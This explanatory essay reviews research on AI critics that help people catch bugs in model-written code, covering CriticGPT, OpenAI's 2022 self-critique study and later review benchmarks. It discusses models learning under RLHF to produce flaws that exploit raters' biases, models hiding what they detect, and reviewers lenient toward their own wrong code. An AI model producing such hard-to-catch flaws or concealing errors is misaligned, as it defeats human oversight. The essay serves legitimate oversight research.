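# Whether AI critics keep pace with stronger code-writing models

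## What critique assistance is, and what keeping pace would mean

Critique assistance means giving a person who must judge a piece of work an AI-written list of its possible faults. Here the work is mostly computer code, also written by a model, called the code writer. The critic is a model that reads the task and the proposed solution and lists the problems it finds. When it looks at changes to a software repository, people usually call it a reviewer. The judge makes the final decision and is normally a person, though some experiments use a model instead. Critique assistance is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise models whose work they cannot fully check unaided.

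The comments look much like those of a human colleague. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, OpenAI's bug-finding critic. ChatGPT had written a Python function that should open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", but the function checked whether the file's full path began with those characters, so it would also accept files in a directory called "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted the line, identified the problem and suggested a safer comparison. A reviewer could easily miss this bug, but can easily confirm it once someone points it out.

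### Training on human ratings

The researchers who built these critics had in mind a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In rough outline, a model gives several answers to the same request, and people rate or rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model, over a great many answers, so that the reward model scores its output more highly. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the core of the method as a model of human preferences that stands in for a reward function.

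Only the rater in this loop checks whether a program works. If the rater misses a bug and gives the program full marks, the reward model learns to score similar programs highly, and training makes the code writer more likely to produce them. Random misses mostly add noise. Consistent misses are worse, because training makes the bugs raters notice rarer but not the ones they overlook. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model with a careless evaluator might learn to give answers that look good and are "systematically flawed in a way that exploits human biases". This is closely related to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

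At the rating step, the rater sees the critic's comments beside the code, keeps the ones that hold up, discards the rest and then gives a mark. Saunders and colleagues point out that this helps only if judging the comments is simpler than judging the code, and their example is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. But a wrong comment wastes the rater's time and may persuade the rater to mark down good code. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and if those are consistent too, training will pick them up in the same way.

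### Keeping pace with what?

The question of whether critics keep pace has several versions, and people can easily cite a result about one as if it answered another.

The most favorable case for keeping pace is a matched critic, which improves whenever the code writer does, often because the same model does both jobs. Keeping pace then depends on whether the critic's skill at finding faults grows as fast as the writer's tendency to leave faults that are hard to find. OpenAI's coding system, Codex, has a matched critic, so in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) expect the raw ability of its writer and its reviewer to rise in parallel.

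The critic may instead improve more slowly than the code writer, or not at all. A company might keep an older model as critic because it is cheaper or because people trust it more. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such a capability gap, though on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems rather than code. Fifteen models solved the problems, and each judged the solutions from all 15. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Their case studies suggest that the rate drops so steeply because weak models contradict themselves within a solution, while strong models carry an early mistake consistently through to a wrong answer.

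That is a problem for anyone who plans to keep using a frozen critic, but it does not show how a matched critic would perform.

Keeping pace also depends on the person judging the code. McAleese and colleagues expect models and critics to go on improving and remark that "Human intelligence will not." Even if a critic kept up perfectly with the code writer, the judge might not be able to tell its correct comments from its mistaken ones. A good critic also doesn't by itself preserve legibility, meaning how easily a judge can tell from reading a solution whether it is correct. An experiment that scores the critic without a human judge doesn't test whether the judge can keep up.

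The volume of code is a separate problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company whose management aimed to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the codebase) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reverts, where developers undo a change after merging it, did not become a larger share of the total. The researchers take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts miss many kinds of defect.

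A survey and interview study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), suggests that rising volume drives developers to AI review, but it provides no evidence that AI review solves the problem. These findings don't directly show whether critics keep pace with stronger code-writing models. A critic of modest skill can add reading capacity for a team with too much code to read, but a team whose remaining bugs have become subtler needs a better critic. A company can easily have both problems, and the amount of code AI now reviews is evidence only about the first.

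### Counting what gets through

A critic's recall is the share of real flaws, or of flawed solutions, that it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct solutions that it faults. Its precision is the share of its complaints that are right.

Recall on its own is nearly worthless, because a critic that objects to everything has perfect recall. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a test in which models reviewed 89 programs that they had written themselves and that a formal solver had proved vulnerable to attack. The models flagged 70 of them, a recall of 79%. But every program in the set was vulnerable, so the test gives no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that answered "vulnerable" every time without reading the code would have scored 100%.

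For safety the quantity that matters most is how much flawed code gets accepted, as a share of all the code written:

missed flaws = flaw rate × (1 − recall)

This assumes that the judge acts on every correct complaint and accepts flawed code when the critic makes no complaint. When the judge is a person, the formula should use the combined recall of the person and the critic. This will be lower than the critic's recall alone if the person dismisses correct complaints, and higher if the person spots flaws the critic missed.

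More bad code can be accepted even when the code writer improves. As an invented example, suppose 20% of solutions are flawed and the critic's recall is 0.8. Then 20% × 0.2 = 4% of all solutions are flawed and slip through. If a better code writer produces flaws in only 10% of its solutions, but they are harder to spot and recall falls to 0.5, missed flaws rise to 10% × 0.5 = 5%. When the flaw rate halves, the share of flaws the critic misses can double, from 0.2 to 0.4, before more bad code gets through, so the break-even recall is 0.6.

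So falling recall alone does not show that oversight is failing. We also need to know the flaw rate. In the result from Zhou and colleagues, the share of wrong solutions that the checker let pass rose about 2.6-fold, from 32% to 83%. On problems like those, fewer errors would get through only if the stronger model were wrong less than about two-fifths as often as the weaker one.

Precision can mislead in the other direction. Hold the critic's skill completely still, with recall at 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and let only the code improve. The figures are again invented, for 1,000 solutions with one complaint at most about each:

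| Flawed solutions | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Correct solutions faulted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 40 | 80 | about 67% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 4 | 98 | about 14% |

Missed flaws have fallen to a tenth of what they were, but only one in seven of the critic's complaints is now worth reading, down from two in three. A developer may well conclude that the critic has got worse. To bring precision back to 67%, the critic would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8%. Trębacz and colleagues observe that people bypass a noisy system, and once they stop reading the comments, the combined recall of person and critic falls, however well the critic performs in a laboratory.

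### Is finding a fault easier than writing the code?

The main argument for optimism is that finding a fault in a solution is easier than producing one. A Sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve but only a minute to check. In computer science, the P versus NP question is a formal version of this idea. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no. Something similar can hold for language models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a reward model built on a small language model, Pythia-1B, that learned to tell correct Hamiltonian cycles (round trips through a network that visit every point once) from incorrect ones. The same model could not produce a single correct cycle.

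How far this applies to code is less clear. A single failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, which favours the critic. But the critic has to search for that input, whereas the Sudoku checker has the whole grid in front of it. Declaring that a program has no faults means judging that it works on every input, which may take as much understanding as writing it did. The argument seems to me strongest for the judge, who only has to confirm a specific complaint and can often do so with an independent check such as a test run.

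How much checking helps also depends on the task. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, none of them on coding. Checking helped most on logic puzzles and mathematics, and least on questions of fact, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

The main argument for doubt, which Saunders and colleagues state alongside the opposing one, is that a model that understood its mistake might not have made it. This doubt is serious for a matched critic, because the gap in knowledge that produced the bug is still there when the model reads the code back. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that the stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, and that the better a model was at solving problems, the more readily it accepted its own wrong solutions. The researchers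 suspect that such models already check their work as they go. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models and 73% of those of DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for two older families. If so, the remaining errors are ones the same model has already checked for and missed.

Using a critic from another model family helped in those experiments, and strong models were particularly good in that role. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones made more strongly correlated errors, so a second model's critique may help less as models improve.

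A small experiment on code gives some support to each side. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewing model then read each draft, without running it, and returned either the same program or a revised one. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 of 33 failing programs and broke 6 of 83 working ones, which raised the share that passed the tests from 71.6% to 84.5%. Opus 4.7, the stronger writer, repaired 3 of its 10 failing programs but broke 3 working ones, so its pass rate stayed at 91.4%.

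Ten failing programs are too few to support a firm recall figure, and the problems the stronger writer failed were presumably harder. The effect of having few failures is still clear. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7's drafts, it also repaired 3, but it broke 13, and the pass rate dropped to 82.8%. No judge checked the reviewer's rewrites before they became final. A person in that role could have rejected the 13 bad rewrites if they could tell which ones were bad.

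## OpenAI's 2022 experiment: larger models criticising their own summaries

Whether critics keep pace with stronger models became measurable in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained five models of increasing ability and had each one criticise its own work. The main task was summarising text, not writing code, but the experiment is still useful because it directly compared how much better the models became at criticising with how much harder their output became to criticise. Most later experiments vary only one of the two.

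### The setup

The task was topic-based summarisation, in which a labeller, one of OpenAI's paid contractors, took a short story, a Wikipedia page or a news article and asked for a summary of one aspect of it. In one example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who never gives orders, and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The question was about the story's setting, and the answer was a medieval kingdom. One critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

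Each model learned several tasks together by imitating human examples: writing summaries, judging whether a summary contained any flaw, writing a critique that named a flaw, and judging whether a critique was valid and helpful. Each critic was therefore a strictly matched critic, because it was the same network as the writer. The researchers wanted this because anything the model had learned as a writer should then also be available to it as a critic.

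The five models were pre-trained on different data, so parameter count was a poor guide to which was stronger. The researchers instead ranked them by their loss after fine-tuning, which measures how badly a model predicts the human-written examples, so a lower loss means a stronger model.

Summaries have no answer key, so labellers' judgements served as the truth. As a check, the researchers added four synthetic tasks in which a program could grade both the answers and the critiques:

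- adding two six-digit numbers, where a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one;
- 3-SAT, which means finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, where a critique names a clause that the answer leaves unsatisfied;
- putting a list of words in alphabetical order, where a critique names a missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order;
- answering several multiple-choice questions about a passage from RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset, where a critique names a wrong answer and corrects it.

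### Two trends in opposite directions

Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labellers found no flaws in over 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Labellers also rated the models' critiques of their own summaries helpful more often as the models grew stronger, even though there were fewer easy flaws to criticise.

The share of helpful self-critiques needs careful interpretation because the researchers made the critic produce a critique every time, even for a perfect summary. A critic with fewer flawed summaries to work on will therefore write more useless critiques, even if it is no worse at finding flaws. So the researchers also counted only the summaries that labellers had been able to fault themselves, and the share of helpful self-critiques rose there too. That second share is close to recall, though for a single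 critique per summary. The flaw rate fell and recall rose, and both changes reduce missed flaws in the formula.

To separate the two trends, Saunders and colleagues had every model criticise every other model's summaries and put the results in a grid. The columns show which model wrote the summaries, with the strongest on the right, and the rows show which model criticised them, with the strongest at the top. Each cell gives the share of the writer's flawed summaries for which the critic wrote a helpful critique.

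The share tends to fall from left to right along a row, as the writer improves and the critic stays the same. It tends to rise up a column, as the critic improves and the summaries stay the same. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, each model criticises its own summaries, so each step combines a loss from summaries that are harder to criticise with a gain from a better critic. The share rose along the diagonal, which means the gain was larger than the loss.

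This distinction explains how two results that seem contradictory can both be right. Zhou and colleagues found that a fixed checker rejected far fewer of a strong model's errors than of a weaker model's, which is a comparison along a row. Testing larger and larger critics on one fixed set of flawed answers is a comparison up a column, and it will almost always show progress. Only the diagonal shows how well a critic does when it is matched to the model it is checking.

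The training data may have affected the rising diagonal. All five models trained on the same critiques, most of which concerned summaries from relatively capable models, so only the strong models were criticising the kind of summary they had practised on. The researchers mention this and believe the effect is minimal.

A more serious problem is that the filter keeps only summaries with flaws that people can see. If a strong model makes an error that labellers overlook, its summary counts as flawless and drops out of the comparison, even though people most need a critic for errors like these.

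A critique could also count as helpful if it only pointed out a minor error. The paper prints ten randomly chosen examples from the strongest model. In one, which involves a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, all five distinct critiques concern the spelling of "principals", and labellers accepted three. The complaint is correct, but a critic can produce many like it without getting better at finding serious errors. Even the best model's critiques were helpful less often than those written by people.

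### Did the critiques help people?

The researchers then gave labellers a summary and asked them to list as many different faults as they could find. Half the labellers worked alone. The others also saw up to eight critiques from the strongest model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the same model, from people doing the job honestly, and from people who had planted a hard-to-detect flaw.

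Assisted labellers found about 50% more faults than unassisted labellers, in roughly the same time. On the model's own summaries, assisted labellers found a fault in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers. They also gave lower marks, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

Labellers who see eight critiques may simply accept bad ones, so those figures alone cannot show that the help was useful. The misleading summaries provide a partial check, because the writer of each one recorded its intended flaw and later reviewed what the other labellers had found. Unassisted labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time and assisted labellers 45%, each give or take 5 points. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted labellers' critiques valid and 71% of the assisted labellers'. The extra critiques were therefore about as sound as the ones people found by themselves, and valid critiques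 per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance.

This is good evidence that critique assistance can work, and it directly addresses the worry that people will believe whatever the critic tells them. But labellers who had help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The biggest increase was in the number of minor faults they found, although they also found more major and critical ones. Because every critique came from one model, the experiment cannot show whether the benefit grows or shrinks as writer and critic improve together.

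In an earlier, less successful experiment, the researchers asked labellers which of two answers was better, a task closer to how RLHF often works in practice. They treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the truth. Human-written critiques made a single labeller measurably more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise. The researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labelling.

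### Noticing a flaw and stating it

A model can signal that a summary is bad without usefully explaining why. To judge whether a summary has flaws, it only has to answer yes or no, and the researchers use the probability of "yes" as a score. If the score reliably identifies bad summaries but the written critiques do not, the model has detected something that the person it is meant to help never learns about. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the company's own summary of the work, calls this gap particularly important for supervising models that might try to mislead people or hide information.

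Comparing discrimination with critique takes some care, because the first produces a number and the second a sentence. Saunders and colleagues measured both by the quality of the answer a person would end up with. They used the labels G, D and C for generator, discriminator and critique.

1. For G, take one answer from the model and measure its quality. The average over many questions is the baseline.
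2. For D, take two answers to the same question, keep the one that the model's own score rates as less likely to be flawed, and measure its quality.
3. For C, take two answers and have the model write a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the fault is. Keep the answer that comes off better, and measure its quality.

Choosing the best of several answers in this way is called best-of-N selection, here with N = 2. Because both answers address the same question, a discriminator cannot score well just by recognising which questions are hard.

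Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives a flawless answer 60% of the time. Then G is 60%. Perfect selection would fail only when both answers were flawed, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the most that D or C could reach is 84%. If selection by score gives 76% and selection by critique gives 70%, then:

- the generator–discriminator gap is 76 − 60 = 16 points, the benefit of the model's ability to tell good answers from bad;
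- the generator–critique gap is 70 − 60 = 10 points, the benefit of showing its critiques to a person;
- the critique–discriminator gap is 76 − 70 = 6 points, which is what the model can detect but does not manage to explain.

On summaries, all three gaps were positive. The first two may have grown slightly with scale, while the critique–discriminator gap stayed roughly constant across the five models. The stronger models were better at both noticing flaws and stating them, but their ability to state flaws did not catch up with their ability to notice them.

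The comparison favours critiques because a person discards the invalid ones in step 3, so the model can offer low-confidence critiques without penalty. No one filters the scores in step 2 this way. This difference probably explains why critiquing did better than discriminating on addition and the reading questions, but critiquing still did worse on summaries.

Showing the person one critique chosen from eight worked better than showing a single unselected one, and showing all eight worked better still, but even this seemed to fall short of the discriminator. The researchers also tried selecting from more answers, which puts more pressure on the critic. When critiques guided the selection, choosing from four answers worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than choosing from four, and stronger models showed no clear advantage. The results were noisy,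 but they give some reason to doubt that more helpful critiques automatically make a better training signal.

Part of the gap may come from statistical patterns that nobody could turn into a useful comment, rather than from hidden knowledge of specific errors. The researchers suggest that a discriminator might recognise a particular labeller's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to be poor. It would then be right about the summary without having found any flaw in it.

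Critiques could also overtake discriminators on some problems. In the paper's example, no human knows about a certain kind of security vulnerability in code. A discriminator trained on human labels cannot learn to spot it, because people will have labelled the vulnerable programs as safe. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, and a person could then confirm that it was real. For code, this seems to me the best argument for written critiques over bare scores, although it depends on the critic finding the problem.

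### The researchers' own doubts

On the synthetic tasks, self-critiques of flawed answers generally improved with scale, but less consistently than on summaries. The critique–discriminator gap was positive for 3-SAT and negative for addition and the reading questions, and it seemed to shrink with scale on most synthetic tasks, but not all. Saunders and colleagues concluded that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend".

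Summarising was also too easy for critiques to help much, since a labeller could do the whole job in about ten minutes. The researchers wanted to try harder tasks with firmer ground truth next, such as coding.

The largest open question was how reinforcement learning, which the researchers did not use, would affect the results. They trained their models to imitate human examples, which gave the models no particular incentive to produce flaws that people miss. RLHF would create that incentive, and the writer's output might then become hard to criticise much faster than it did as models grew in the 2022 experiment. Reinforcement learning could also improve the critic, and the researchers did not know which effect would be larger.

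Later work has taken up parts of this question. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF and revisited the comparison with discriminators on code. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains a critic for code, but treats the code writer as a black box, so only the critic changes. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter critic trained by reinforcement learning improved the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model, though by less than it improved those of smaller models. This comparison varies the size of the answering model but not that of the critic.

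*ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a setup closer to the missing experiment. The code writer and the critic are two small sets of weights added to one shared model, and the critic trains on the writer's output as that output changes. But the basic reward comes from running hidden tests, so the setup lacks the pressure to win human approval that worried Saunders and colleagues.

### Has anyone repeated it on code?

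Partial versions exist, but nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on code and published the results, using written critiques and a series of 2025 or 2026 models as both writers and critics.

The 2022 pattern has held up when only the critic's size changes. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a score for identifying errors rose from 12.5% to 29.9% to 45.1% as the critic grew from 1.5 to 7 to 72 billion parameters. This comparison doesn't account for the increasing difficulty of the work being criticised.

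In a small experiment by Xiang and colleagues, two models each tried to repair their own failing programs and the other's. Opus 4.7, the stronger model, repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs, five more than GPT-5.5 did, so it was also the better critic of those drafts. It did much worse on its own few failures, but two models from different companies cannot show a trend.

The nearest equivalent is a review experiment by Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They had ten recent models make requested changes to open-source Python projects. Hidden tests, based on the original developers' tests, determined which changes were correct. For each model, they collected 109 pairs of attempts at the same request, one correct and one wrong. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 attempts without being told which model had written each one. The reviewers could write and run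 tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

Three of the ten are successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which gives something like a series of increasing strength:

| Model | Requests completed as code writer | Wrong code accepted as reviewer | Correct code rejected as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| Opus 5 | 80.8% | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 77.0% | 7.8% |

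The newer releases were better at reviewing code from all sources. They rejected more correct code, but the extra errors they caught outweighed this. The best of them still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong code.

Their reviews of their own code are less encouraging. Opus 5 accepted 94% of its own wrong attempts and 88% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. The reviewer therefore improved by 13 points on other models' errors but by only 3 on its own, and with 109 wrong attempts per model, those 3 points could easily be chance. The diagonal, where each model reviews its own work, is nearly flat here but rose clearly in the 2022 experiment.

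OpenAI's models showed a different problem. The three GPT reviewers were more lenient with their own code, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code, against 37–52% of other models', and rejected 14–34% of their own correct code, against 45–61% of other models'. Leniency, rather than difficulty seeing their own errors, mostly explains why they accepted more of their own wrong code. When results were pooled over code from all ten models, the reviews by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 were barely better than guessing.

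None of this refutes the 2022 result. Cuadron and Gupta measured reviewers' verdicts on programs, while Saunders and colleagues measured whether a written comment helped a person. A reviewer that wrongly accepts a program might still have flagged the faulty line if asked for the program's worst problem. The errors were also harder to catch, since most had already survived the agents' own tests, whereas the summary writers in 2022 had not checked their work this way.

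## CriticGPT: bug-finding critics at different model sizes

In June 2024, two years after the summarisation experiment, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI published results from testing critics on code. The programs came from real requests to ChatGPT. The critic, CriticGPT, learned through RLHF, whereas the 2022 critics had only imitated human examples. All the models belong to the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old, so the relationships between the percentages are more likely to still hold than the percentages themselves.

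### Bugs made to order

Training a critic with RLHF requires people to rate its critiques, but a rater who can't find the bug in a program can't tell whether a critique missed it. Many ordinary ChatGPT answers contain no serious bug, so critiquing them teaches the critic little. The researchers dealt with both problems by paying contractors to insert bugs into the answers.

A contractor added a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug in a short comment, as if they had just caught it in code review. Contractors also had access to a working critic and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. The researchers gave contractors a newer critic twice during the project.

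The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own bug description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the known bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall.

A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the comparisons started from the same pre-trained model, and CriticGPT received less fine-tuning, so its advantage came from the critique data rather than a larger model.

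The inserted bugs seem to have been essential. Contractors comparing the same two critiques of ordinary low-rated code often disagreed about which was better, and they agreed more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than people made that comparison.

The researchers tested the critics on two sets of programs. One contained bugs that people had inserted, which were held back from training. The other contained natural errors in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had noticed and explained. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. Neither set contains the natural mistakes that people overlook, which are the ones RLHF would reinforce.

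### Searching for a better critique

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial claim. In the "/safedir" program, CriticGPT found the faulty path check, but it also warned that opening the file in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other complaints about the program.

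Their method for controlling this trade is a search called Force Sampling Beam Search. A CriticGPT critique is a series of passages quoted from the program, called highlights, each followed by a comment. The search builds up critiques one highlight at a time:

1. Force the critic to begin by quoting a passage, so that it has to comment on something, and sample four versions.
2. Score the versions with the reward model and keep the best two.
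3. Force each of those two to quote and discuss another passage, again sampling four versions of each.
4. Repeat the selection and extension until there have been four rounds, which produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest final score.

The final score is:

score = reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

In an invented example, one critique has two highlights and a reward-model score of 1.0, while another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the longer one does, 1.9 to 1.6. The reward-model score limits padding because a worthless comment should lower it.

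The researchers tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting as the standard. Higher settings produced more comprehensive critiques but also more invented bugs and nitpicks. Nobody knew which setting was best for RLHF, because collecting data and training separately for each one was too expensive.

The same trade-off appears in systems that use several AI reviewers. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) reports that additional reviewers caught more of the important bugs but also raised more false alarms. Another model that checked the reviewers' comments reduced false alarms, but it could also remove comments about real bugs.

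### Better critiques, and what people added to them

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique both caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also accept that some people could surely have beaten the models.

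The choice of bugs probably worked against the critics, because contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a critic sometimes missed, and no similar rule removed bugs that people found easy. But CriticGPT had trained on many bugs made the same way by people from the same pool.

On natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. They also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). In both cases, 50% would mean no preference. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that CriticGPT's reported results are preferences or comparisons between critiques. They are not recall figures, so they can't be used in the formula for missed flaws.

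Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on the natural errors, partly because it had become more cautious. It had also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The search made its critiques more comprehensive again.

To study human–critic teams, the researchers gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The teams' critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted people. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's to those of unassisted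 people.

The person therefore contributed mostly by removing bad comments. This is valuable, but the team's recall still depended heavily on the critic. If a critic starts to miss harder bugs, a person who mainly filters its comments won't catch many of them.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques lowered the ratings of supposedly flawless answers this much only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some raters may have believed a bad critique. Still, it suggests that a critic can help people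 find flaws in data that training would otherwise have treated as perfect.

### The size curve

McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes with the same method, measuring each critic's size by its pre-training compute as a share of GPT-4's. They ran these critics without the search and compared them with ChatGPT models of various sizes prompted to do the same job. Contractors judged whether each critique identified the inserted bug. Larger models missed fewer bugs, and the trained critics missed substantially fewer than the prompted models.

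The researchers roughly estimated the size of this advantage by extending the trend line for prompted ChatGPT until it reached CriticGPT's miss rate. By this estimate, prompted ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. They call the extrapolation naive because it assumes that the trend continues unchanged well beyond the models they tested.

The 30-fold figure also applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on. On natural errors, the same version of the critic was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT, so by that measure critic training wasn't equivalent to any increase in compute. CriticGPT's critiques of natural errors were more precise, but the 30-fold estimate doesn't measure precision.

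The bigger limitation for judging whether critics keep pace is that every critic reviewed the same kind of program with the same kind of bug. This is equivalent to comparing results up one column of the grid from the 2022 experiment. A company that pre-trains a larger model gets both a better critic and a better code writer, but the curve doesn't show how much harder the new writer's bugs would be to catch.

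Repeating the experiment on a stronger model's programs wouldn't fully solve this either, because a contractor made each bug. How subtle the bug was depended on the contractor's ingenuity and on the critic they were trying to get past.

Training helped critics across the range of sizes, so a company that trains a new critic alongside each new code writer might expect the benefit to recur. If the company keeps an old critic, the benefit is only a head start. The 30-fold compute estimate compares critics with one another, not with code writers, so it doesn't show that an old critic could cope until the code writer's compute had grown by that much.

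*A-ProS* (2026) varied the code writer as well as the critic. GPT-4 and GPT-5 tackled problems from the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, with feedback from one of three critic models. The critics ranked in the same order for both writers. Switching from the worst critic to the best helped GPT-4 solve seven more problems and GPT-5 five more. The relative gain fell more sharply, from 22.6% to 5.9%, mainly because GPT-5 solved far more problems with any critic. The experiment had no human judges, so it measured how well the models used the feedback, not whether a person could have checked the result.

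### Bugs that a classifier missed

The 2022 experiment found that models detected more flaws in summaries than they could usefully explain. To test whether this also held for code, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call discriminators, to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models struggled, and performance improved steadily with model size. This pattern also reassured the researchers that the inserted bugs had no trivial giveaway.

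The researchers then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of them. If the classifier's score had captured everything the model could detect, critics should rarely have succeeded in these cases. They concluded that this kind of training was not sufficient to reveal what a model knows, and left the comparison between detecting and explaining to future work.

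The 54% comes from cases selected because the classifier failed, so it doesn't prove that critics are better than classifiers. McAleese and colleagues give no matching figure for bugs that critics missed and the classifier caught. A critic also gets credit for naming the bug even if its other comments are wrong, while a classifier outputs a single score. But the result does show that the two methods miss different bugs. Using both would probably catch more, although people would have to deal with the false alarms from both.

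### Competition problems, where critiques didn't help

Most of the CriticGPT experiments measured whether a critique mentioned a bug. An appendix describes a more direct test, in which people decided which of two programs was correct.

The researchers used hard competition problems, similar to those in DeepMind's Code Contests, that came with tests to show whether a program works. Their version of GPT-4 rarely solved such problems, so they sampled it many times to get a passing solution and paired this with a failing one. A critic wrote a critique of each program. Contractors then read the programs and critiques and picked the program they thought had passed.

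The conditions were very different from those in the main experiments:

| | Main experiments | Competition test |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's task | Write a critique of one program | Pick the passing program from a pair |
| Time | About 50 minutes (median) | 20 minutes at most |
| Running the code | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Critic | CriticGPT, usually with the search | An early GPT-4-sized critic, without the search |
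| Source of the bugs | Mostly inserted by contractors, or already noticed by a rater | The model's own failed attempts |
| How the result was scored | People rated the critiques | A test suite determined the right answer |

The results were "broadly negative". Contractors who saw critiques did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People's accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, so there was plenty of room for a useful critic to help.

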